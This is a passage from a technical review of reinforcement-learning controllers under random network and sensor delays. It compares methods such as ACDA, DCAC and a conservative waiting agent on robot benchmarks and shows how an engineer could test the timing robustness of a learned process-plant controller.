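3. The matrix travels back with the time stamp of the original reading.
4. The layer subtracts the stamp from the current time to get the delay, and loads the row for that delay into its buffer. It discards a matrix that is older than the last one it accepted, or whose delay exceeds the number of rows.
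5. At every step, the layer carries out the next action in the buffer. If the buffer runs out, it repeats the last action.

For example, if a matrix stamped 17 arrives at step 20, the layer loads the third row. If no newer matrix has arrived by step 22, the machine carries out the third action in that row. The method uses only the layer's clock, so the two computers' clocks don't need to be synchronized.

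Filling in the rows is hard because the policy's choice depends on matrices still in transit. To choose an action that will take effect three steps after the reading, it needs a prediction of what the machine will do in those steps. The learning algorithm, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), assumes that the earlier matrices also took three steps and looks up the actions in their third rows. A recurrent network trained as a model of the machine then simulates the effect of those actions, starting from the measured state, and the policy chooses its action from the result. The assumption holds while the delay is constant but fails for a while after the delay jumps.

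### Delays recorded in a library and an office

Wikman and colleagues tested ACDA with three artificial delay processes and two recorded ones.

| Delay process | Usual delay (steps) | Long delays (steps) | Average (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state, short | 1 or 2 | 22 to 24, in spells of about 20 steps | 4.1 |
| Two-state, long | 4 | 32, in spells of about 32 steps | 7.2 |
| Queue | varies with the length of the queue | no upper limit | 2.9 |
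| Library Wi-Fi, busy lunch hours | 1 | above 16 about 1% of the time, at most 49 | 2.8 |
| Office Wi-Fi, after hours | 1 | above 5 about 1% of the time, at most 49 | 1.2 |

To make the recordings, a laptop sent a packet over Wi-Fi every 8 milliseconds to a wired server, which returned it immediately. The recordings cover 100,000 round trips in each place. The simulation replays them in order, so a slow trip tends to follow another slow trip, as it did on the network. The longest delay, 49 steps, is about 0.4 seconds.

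The tasks were to control five simulated robots that walk, run or hop in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Wikman and colleagues added 5% noise to the actions, because without randomness delay would in theory not hurt performance. They trained each algorithm for a million steps, ran ten test episodes every 10,000 steps, and reported the best average return.

Two of the baselines, BPQL and VDPO, are designed for constant delay. BPQL trains its critic on the current state instead of the augmented state, which makes learning easier, and VDPO imitates an expert that acts without delay. To keep the delay constant, both ran with a buffer that holds each action until an assumed maximum delay has passed. The other baselines include ordinary SAC, which was used at Kolding and ignores the delay here, and Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), a 2020 algorithm for random delays. The table gives returns for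 the library delays, with the standard deviation over the ten test episodes.

| Robot | SAC | DCAC | BPQL, 16 steps assumed | VDPO, 16 steps assumed | ACDA | Best fixed-delay method with a shorter assumed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 ± 181 | 983 ± 2 | 2,423 ± 349 | 2,347 ± 329 | 4,381 ± 925 | 4,133 ± 1,468 |
| Humanoid | 955 ± 218 | 266 ± 97 | 939 ± 339 | 1,008 ± 479 | 5,606 ± 17 | 5,245 ± 1,478 |
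| HalfCheetah | 3,325 ± 214 | 1,040 ± 23 | 3,209 ± 991 | 4,159 ± 902 | 8,369 ± 197 | 8,672 ± 302 |
| Hopper | 616 ± 420 | 40 ± 21 | 2,825 ± 627 | 1,797 ± 879 | 3,203 ± 17 | 3,062 ± 937 |
| Walker2d | 514 ± 244 | 232 ± 221 | 995 ± 230 | 2,696 ± 1,768 | 4,425 ± 80 | 4,800 ± 765 |

The spread covers only the episodes of one trained policy, so it does not show how much the result would change if training were repeated. The comparison apparently has one training run per combination.

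Ordinary SAC performed very poorly when long delays were common. On HalfCheetah it scored 3,325 with the library delays, but 21 with the queue and −159 with the long two-state process. The constant-delay methods failed on Humanoid when occasional periods of long delay forced them to wait 24 steps for every action. BPQL scored 585 and VDPO 417, compared with 4,609 for ACDA.

### Where adapting to the delay did not help

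The last column of the table weakens the case for ACDA. BPQL and VDPO do much better when the assumed delay is close to the usual one and the policy tolerates occasional longer delays. When all the assumed delays that Wikman and colleagues tried are counted, ACDA was best in 15 of 25 combinations of robot and delay process. On Ant with the long two-state process, VDPO with an assumed delay of four steps scored 3,980 ± 332, and ACDA scored 2,867 ± 1,172.

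Assuming a short delay is also risky. Under the short two-state process, VDPO with an assumed delay of two steps had a best score of 5,625 on HalfCheetah, but its performance collapsed during training. The tables do not show this collapse because they report the best checkpoint.

ACDA also depends on consecutive delays being similar. Wikman and colleagues tested it on two processes that draw every delay independently, and it scored lower than BPQL in four of ten cases. The largest gap was on Humanoid, where ACDA scored 4,016 ± 1,717 and BPQL scored 5,528 ± 40. Consecutive delays on real networks are usually similar, so this weakness matters less there than in a training simulator that draws delays independently, as the one for Kolding did.

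Discarding late readings is another limitation. It loses little information when each reading contains the robot's whole state, but a plant's sensors measure only part of its state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* instead updates an estimate of the current state using every reading that has arrived, in any order. If R1 in the first table were a laboratory result for product quality, it would still be worth using at step 5, because R3 might contain only temperatures.

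### Treating every delay as the longest

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, take the opposite approach. Their conservative agent stores each reading and uses it only when its age equals the longest possible delay, as in the last column of the first table. They prove that this turns the random delay into a constant one, so any constant-delay method works without changes.

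Their experiments confirm this. On the ant robot, BPQL with the conservative agent scored 3,680 ± 167 when the delay varied up to 5 steps and 3,762 ± 112 when it was fixed at 5. The corresponding scores were 2,745 ± 112 and 2,832 ± 103 for 10 steps, and 1,977 ± 248 and 2,079 ± 157 for 20. The spread is over five training runs, so it is more informative than the spread in the ACDA results.

Lee and colleagues also compared it with methods built for variable delay. They averaged scores over six tasks, normalized so that random actions score 0 and SAC without delay scores 1.

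| Longest delay (steps) | Conservative agent with BPQL | DCAC | SAC with a learned model that predicts the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The comparison favours waiting, though, because a policy in these tasks must use readings in order and can advance by at most one reading per step. The age of its data therefore never decreases. Once one reading takes the full five steps to arrive, every later reading is also five steps old when the policy uses it. With delays drawn uniformly from one to five steps, this almost always happens within the first 20 steps, so the other methods had little fresh data to exploit and the conservative agent lost almost nothing by waiting.

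Waiting for the slowest reading keeps readings in order, which can help a policy learn. On a pendulum task, Lee and colleagues found that a policy learned better and more steadily when it used readings in the order they were taken instead of the order they arrived. The difference grew as the delays became more random. But time stamps are enough to keep the order without the wait.

In the small numerical example, suppose every reading takes one to four steps to arrive with equal probability, commands take effect at once, and a disturbance pushes y to 1. A controller that knows the model exactly and waits until readings are four steps old accumulates a squared error of 3.43 before it removes the deviation. A controller that uses each timestamped reading as soon as it arrives detects the disturbance after 2.2 steps on average, and its squared error averages 2.54. Waiting therefore raises the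 squared error by 35%. If nine readings in ten take one step and the tenth takes four, waiting raises it by 82%, because the controller always waits as long as the rare delay.

### Replacing old actions in the training data

DCAC, from *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, changes the training instead of the timing. Like SAC, it learns from stored steps, many of them taken by older versions of the policy. Normally, the critic can't learn from several consecutive stored rewards at once, because the current policy would have acted differently and earned different rewards.

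Delay provides a way around this. If the total delay is four steps, an action chosen now cannot affect the next four readings. The algorithm can take a short stretch of stored data, replace the actions that had not yet taken effect with those the current policy would choose, and keep the readings and rewards. The critic then learns from several real rewards at once, with fewer estimates between an action and its effect. When the delay varies, the recorded delays determine how long each usable stretch is, so the method needs them when it trains on the data, but not when the policy acts.

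In the original experiments, DCAC performed much better than its baselines, both at a constant delay of five steps and with random delays drawn from Wi-Fi measurements. About nine in ten one-way delays in those measurements lasted one or two steps. The few very long delays were clipped to a maximum, which had no visible effect on performance.

DCAC did much worse in later tests with longer delays. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.03 as the longest delay rose from 5 to 20 steps. On Hopper with delays of up to 20 steps, it earned 12.8, less than random actions did. In Wikman and colleagues' tests, it earned less than 60 on Hopper in four of the five delay processes. They point out that a DCAC policy has no control over when its action will take effect.

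When delays were drawn independently from the 2020 Wi-Fi measurements, however, their rerun of DCAC scored 5,095 on Humanoid, more than ACDA. The reported spread for that result is zero, which is very unlikely across ten noisy episodes, so the figure may be unreliable. Both later teams ran the original code, but they were comparing it with their own methods and may have tuned it less.

### Stamping and buffering in a control system

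An engineer can apply the conservative agent's idea to an existing policy without any new learning algorithm:

1. The DCS stamps each measurement with the time at which it read the sensor.
2. The program that runs the policy stores the readings in order of their stamps.
3. At each action, the program gives the policy the reading of a fixed age.
4. Each command carries the time at which it should take effect, and a buffer in the DCS holds it until then.

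The fourth step needs a common clock unless all the timing is done on the plant side, as in the interaction layer. If readings are always delayed by four steps and commands by three, the total delay is seven steps, so the augmented state has to include the last seven actions.

With readings four steps old and no command delay, the numerical example needs only one formula to estimate the present deviation:

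y(k) = 0.656·y(k−4) + 0.1·[u(k−1) + 0.9·u(k−2) + 0.81·u(k−3) + 0.729·u(k−4)]

Without the buffer, the policy would need a different formula for each age, and a time stamp to choose between them.

The fixed age can be shorter than the longest recorded delay. On the library network, waiting for the slowest reading would take 49 steps, but 16 steps would cover about 99% of readings. Lee and colleagues suggest using such a cutoff when delays have a long tail, and reusing the previous reading when a new one arrives too late. The policy should train with these late readings replaced in the same way, because the delay is no longer strictly constant.

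In the column from the latency budget, readings are up to 11 seconds old when the policy acts. The program can make this delay constant by interpolating between readings to estimate the value from exactly 11 seconds ago. The later of the two readings it needs will have arrived by then. This adds about 5.5 seconds to the average age, less than 2% of the column's five-minute dead time. In a flow loop with one second of dead time, the same added delay would do far more harm than the jitter.

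### From robots to slow processes

The robots in these studies act every 0.008 to 0.05 seconds. Twenty steps of delay last 0.16 seconds for Hopper and one second for Ant, long enough for a robot to stumble. The worst delay recorded in the library, 0.4 seconds, would have little effect on a column that takes minutes to respond. The large gains from adapting to network jitter are therefore unlikely to carry over to slow processes.

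Analysers are a more likely source of harmful jitter in a plant. A result from the five-minute chromatograph in the first section is five minutes old when it arrives and almost ten when the next one replaces it, not counting the sample's travel time. A policy that acts every minute receives the same value about five times in a row. Interpolating at a fixed age of ten minutes would make the input regular but add about two and a half minutes to the average delay. Giving the policy the result's age as an input would avoid the extra delay, but the training simulator would then have to imitate the analyser's cycle.

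Slow processes also have less reliable models, which makes waiting more harmful. Suppose the deviation in the numerical example actually fades by 5% a step, while the model assumes 10%. A prediction one step ahead is then about 5% too low, and a prediction four steps ahead is about 19% too low. Random disturbances had a related effect in the robot results. When Wikman and colleagues lengthened a constant delay from 3 to 24 steps on HalfCheetah, BPQL's return fell by 37% with 5% noise on the actions and by 74% with 20% noise.

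Training would also be slower. A million steps take almost two years at one action a minute, so a plant would have to use a simulator, as at Kolding, and any error in the simulator would affect the model ACDA learns. Wikman and colleagues tested each policy with the same robot, noise and delay process it had trained on, so their results don't show how a policy would perform on a network with different delays.

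A fixed-age buffer partly avoids that question, because the policy's communication delay is the same on any network whose delays stay within the chosen limit. Training can then focus on varying the process dead time, which a buffer at the policy's end cannot make constant.

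## A 2026 benchmark of timing changes, and a timing test for a plant

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained most of their policies at normal timing, froze them and then changed the timing, unlike Wikman and colleagues. Their benchmark has 273 test conditions and compares six ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms with 17 built to tolerate differences between training and use. Most conditions change physical properties such as gravity or friction, and the timing tests all use simulated robots. But the timing changes are defined precisely enough that an engineer could reuse them on a process controller.

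### Three changes to the timing

An observation delay gives the policy an old reading. The simulator stores readings with their time stamps and interpolates between the two on either side of time t − δ. If a robot's sensors are read every 8 milliseconds and the delay is 3 milliseconds, the policy receives five eighths of the latest reading plus three eighths of the one before. Delays can therefore be shorter than a control step. If t − δ falls before the start of the run, the policy gets the first reading.

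An action delay holds each command in a buffer for a whole number of control steps, δ. The robot carries out the command from δ steps ago and repeats the initial command until the buffer has filled.

The third change lengthens the control period, the time for which the robot holds each command:

Δt = Δt₀ + ξ

Here Δt₀ is the normal period and ξ is a random extension drawn from an exponential distribution, so most extensions are short and a few are long. The simulator draws the average extension once per run and a new ξ at every decision. It then rounds the period to a whole number of simulation steps. Since ξ is never negative, this change can only make a policy act less often.

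| Simulated task | Timing change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot that acts every 8 ms | Observation delay | 2–4, 4–8 or 8–16 ms |
| Hopper | Action delay | 8 ms, or a random choice of 0 or 8 ms per run |
| Hopper, with physical changes and noise | Action delay | 8 or 16 ms, drawn per run |
| Pusher, an arm that pushes an object | Longer control period | 2.5 to 20 ms on average |
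| Unitree G1, a humanoid that acts every 20 ms | Action delay | 20 to 80 ms |
| Franka arm opening a drawer, which acts every 17 ms | Action delay | 50 or 67 ms |

On Hopper and Pusher, each algorithm trained five times from different random seeds, and each trained policy ran for 20 episodes per condition.

### What the timing changes cost

The largest loss that Chen and colleagues attribute to timing came from delaying actions on Hopper. They tested their strongest policy trained by interaction and their strongest trained on recorded data, and a delay of one or two steps lowered the score by about two thirds. According to them, a late action makes a balancing robot fall, whereas other machines would only move more slowly.

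The policy trained by interaction, ATLA-SA-PPO, has a recurrent network with a history of 100 steps. But its training included no delays, so it gave the policy no incentive to learn to infer them.

On Pusher, physical changes lowered the score most. Moving the goal came second and lowered it by about a quarter, so the longer control period presumably lowered it by less. These results don't establish that action delay is worse than an irregular control period, because the two tests used different robots and Hopper never ran with a longer period. The order could be different for a temperature loop, which, unlike Hopper, cannot fall over.

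Physical changes also lowered the score more than timing changes did on Hopper. Combining all the changes in a test cut the score to less than half its normal value on both robots.

### Whether randomized training helped

On the standard tasks, the benchmark's domain randomization varied gravity, body dimensions and motor strength by up to 10% either way, but not timing. Even so, DR-SAC, which combines this randomization with SAC, scored highest of 16 algorithms when commands arrived late.

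That result counts against the view that a policy has to train on varied delays to tolerate them. Varying the physics may have had a similar effect, perhaps by making the policy more cautious. The algorithm may also have helped, since methods of SAC's type generally scored higher on the walking robots. DR-SAC led a group of policies that had not trained on delayed commands, so its lead doesn't show how it would compare with one that had.

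Across the physical changes, the algorithms built for robustness scored 10.3 points above the ordinary ones at the mildest of four levels and 5.1 points above them at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. If timing changes have a similar effect, training on a range of delays would help less the further a delay falls outside that range.

In the drawer task, the policy called DR-PPO did train with varied timing. Its action delays ranged from zero to two steps, and friction, mass and damping also varied. Chen and colleagues then tested it under 14 conditions outside its training ranges, two of which were delays of three and four steps. It opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes overall. Even if every failure had happened at one of those two delays, it would have succeeded there about 94% of the time. It therefore coped with delays up to twice the longest in training,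 although the drawer may simply be insensitive to delay.

However, DR-PPO exceeded the allowed strain on the arm's joint limits in every episode. SPiDR-PPO, which was trained on similar variations but also penalizes uncertain safety outcomes, opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the allowance in 84% of episodes. The violations may be unrelated to timing, but they are still a reason to record valve movement and limit violations alongside the control error on a plant.

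The humanoid results are harder to interpret. The two policies with the highest scores completed only about a quarter of their 20-second runs under action delay. According to an appendix, though, SPiDR-PPO led in both score and survival. It is also unclear whether DR-PPO was trained with delay on this robot. The general training ranges include delays of one to three steps, but the settings listed for DR-PPO include only sensor noise and pushes.

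Chen and colleagues do not report how much performance a policy loses under normal timing when it is trained with randomized timing. Measuring this would require two policies that differ only in whether their training delays varied, both tested without delay. In the small numerical example, the loss was large, with the gain falling from 9 to 3.3.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* gives more direct evidence for randomization, through tests with changed delay distributions. However, a steady score across delays doesn't necessarily show robustness. DCAC's score hardly changed when the delays did, probably because it was poor everywhere. A good policy should do better when delays get shorter, since it could always wait to recreate the longer ones.

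### Adapting the changes to a process controller

Before handing a learned controller over to a plant, an engineer can freeze the policy and put a layer of code between it and the process simulator to change the timing. This layer should differ from the robot benchmark in three ways. It should pass on the last stored value instead of interpolating, because a DCS does the same. It has to shorten the control interval as well as lengthen it. It should also drop some messages, since Alves Neto lists packet loss, along with delay and jitter, among the things to vary in training.

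Suppose the policy acts every 5 seconds, the DCS scans every second, and the process has a dead time of 30 seconds. As in the section on control intervals, the process has a gain of 1 and a time constant of 60 seconds. A formula takes the place of the neural network so that the exact boundary can be calculated:

Δu = −G·{[y(k) − y(k−1)] + y(k)/12}

With G = 1, this is the PI-like policy from that section. G = 1.5 represents a policy that a reward for speed has made more aggressive. After a setpoint change at normal timing, the policy overshoots by about 7% with G = 1 and about 32% with G = 1.5.

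The grid below is an illustration chosen to suit this loop and does not come from a standard.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Added delay | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 s |
| Control interval | 2, 3, 5 and 10 s |
| Jitter | None; a new delay at every action; a new delay every ten minutes |

With jitter, the layer draws each delay between zero and twice the listed value. It should keep the newest reading that has arrived, as a DCS would, so the readings in use will on average be somewhat newer than the drawn delays imply.

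Each run starts with a small change of setpoint and records four things:

- overshoot, as a percentage of the change
- decay, which is the height of each peak as a percentage of the previous peak on the same side
- valve travel, the sum of all movements in either direction
- time to settle, after which the error stays below 5% of the change

The change has to be small enough that the valve doesn't reach its end stops. If it does, the stops limit the oscillation, and one that would otherwise grow looks steady. Valve friction can also sustain a small oscillation, so it helps to run the test once with friction in the simulator and once without.

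### Finding the boundary

At the normal 5-second interval and without jitter, the decay is:

| Added delay | Next peak, G = 1 | Next peak, G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | under 1% | 10% |
| 15 s | 9% | 45% |
| 30 s | 28% | 104% |
| 45 s | 58% | 183% |
| 60 s | 97% | over 200% |
| 75 s | 146% | over 200% |

The oscillation stops dying out when each peak is as large as the one before. This happens at about 61 seconds of added delay for G = 1 and about 29 seconds for G = 1.5. With a neural network, the engineer has to find this point by simulation. If the peaks shrink at 60 seconds and grow at 75, halving the gap with each of four more runs locates the boundary to within a second. The coarse grid is still necessary, because a policy with a Smith predictor can be unstable at one delay and stable again at a longer one.

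The largest added delay at which the oscillation still dies out depends strongly on the control interval:

| Control interval | G = 1 | G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | unstable without added delay | unstable without added delay |
| 2 s | 12 s | 2 s |
| 3 s | 30 s | 13 s |
| 5 s | 61 s | 29 s |
| 10 s | about 120 s | about 50 s |

This policy tolerates more delay when it acts less often, because its integral action slows down. Testing only longer control periods, as the robot benchmark does, would therefore miss the danger of shorter ones. The longer interval also slows recovery, so the test has to count settling time as well as decay. A policy that outputs a valve position from current readings would usually tolerate less delay at a 10-second interval.

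If a plausible interval lies too close to the boundary, running the policy at its training interval is the simplest remedy.

### How many runs with jitter

One run per grid cell is enough without noise or jitter, but jitter makes each run different, so a single good run proves little. When a new delay is drawn at every action, the loop responds mostly to the average delay. Delays that last ten minutes matter more because they give the loop's oscillation time to grow. Its period is about four minutes at G = 1.5 with 30 seconds of added delay.

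Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, give a formula for the number of runs:

N ≥ (1/ε)·[r − 1 + ln(MK/δ) + √(2(r − 1)·ln(MK/δ))]

M is the number of candidate controllers and K is the number of measures recorded. For each measure, the engineer sets the limit at the r-th worst result of the N runs. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability that a new run exceeds any one of these limits is then at most ε.

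For one policy and four measures, with r = 1, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 120 runs. At most one new run in 20 should then exceed the worst overshoot among them. Making this claim for all 40 grid cells with jitter together takes only 194 runs per cell, because ln(MK/δ) grows slowly. That is 7,760 runs in total, which is feasible for a simple process simulator.

The guarantee covers only runs drawn from the same distribution as the test runs. If the plant's network sometimes stalls for two minutes and the test never includes such a stall, the limit doesn't apply to runs with one.

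### Putting the real controller in the loop

A simulated delay is a guess about how long the hardware will take. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller runs on its real hardware and controls a simulated process, so its actual computing and communication times affect the result.

Gracia and colleagues did this with a Siemens S7-1500, a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a rugged computer for running industrial equipment. A PC simulated a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket and exchanged data with the PLC over OPC UA. The PLC adjusted the feed flow and the cooling every 75 seconds. The simulated reactor kept running while the PLC computed, so the reactor had already changed by the time a late answer arrived.

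The controller used model predictive control (MPC) and was not learned. At each step, MPC uses a process model to search for the best sequence of future actions, then carries out the first one. The search takes a variable number of iterations, and the PLC ran a fixed number of them in each of its cycles so that its other tasks could continue in between.

The test used ε = 3%, r = 5 and δ = one in a million. With 54 candidate settings and two measures, the formula required 1,156 runs. Each run changed the setpoints once at a random time, and the temperature of the incoming feed varied throughout. With the selected settings, the longest time to compute and deliver an action was 1.98 seconds. The fifth-worst run needed 246 iterations, and 99.5% of 1,000 new runs needed no more than that.

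A delay of 1.98 seconds is 2.6% of the 75-second interval. The test therefore shows that the PLC was fast enough, but it shows little about how the reactor would behave with a slower one. At the 5-second interval of the worked example, the same delay would take up 40% of the interval, though the 30-second dead time would still matter much more. The runs were probably faster than real time, since each covered almost three hours of reactor operation and 1,156 of them would otherwise have taken about 140 days. Skipping the idle time between actions is sensible, but a test that does so cannot reveal a delay that occurs only once a day.

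The test arrangement and the formula for the number of runs also apply to a learned policy. The formula doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, and Gracia and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on validating neural network controllers. The computing times do not apply, because a neural network of fixed size does the same arithmetic at every step. Its computing time should therefore vary less than that of an MPC search, and most of the jitter will probably come from the data link and from other programs on the same computer. The results for staying within limits don't apply either, because this MPC had the limits built into its search and a learned policy usually does not.

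### What to log on the plant first

A simulator test covers only the delays that someone thought to include. If the policy trained on the same simulator, training and test also share the simulator's errors. For example, the simulator may use a constant dead time when the plant's dead time depends on flow. In the worked example, if the whole 30-second delay came from flow through a pipe, halving the throughput would add another 30 seconds. That is just beyond the boundary for G = 1.5, with no fault in the network or the DCS. A simulated plant also has no worn valves, frozen sensors or operators who change filter settings.

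The test grid should therefore cover a range based on measurements from the plant. Chen and colleagues did this for a robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. They measured an execution delay of 83 milliseconds from the real robot's logs and made it the second of four severity levels, so the test covered both shorter and longer delays.

On a plant, the program that will run the policy can be connected before it controls anything. It reads the measurements and writes its commands to a spare tag in the DCS that moves no valve. For each action, the log should contain:

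1. the time at which the DCS read the sensor
2. the time at which the program received the reading
3. the time at which the program sent its command
4. the time at which the DCS wrote the command to its output

With these times, the engineer can replace the assumed waits in a latency budget with measured ones. The DCS and the program may have different clocks, so the engineer has to measure the difference between them regularly, or a slow clock will look like latency. The log should also record how many readings arrived late, twice or not at all. Ordinary plant databases may be unsuitable for this, because many store a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount.

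The log has to run long enough to include busy periods, such as a start-up, a flood of alarms or a nightly backup. The longest delays and the order in which delays occur matter more than the average delay. Replaying the recorded sequence in the simulator, as Wikman and colleagues did with their Wi-Fi measurements, preserves both.

The spare tag doesn't test the remaining delay, which is in the valve and the process. An operator can measure it by moving the real valve a small step by hand and recording when the valve moves and when the measurement responds. Repeating the step at low, normal and high throughput gives the range of dead times, and varying its size shows how much of the delay comes from friction.
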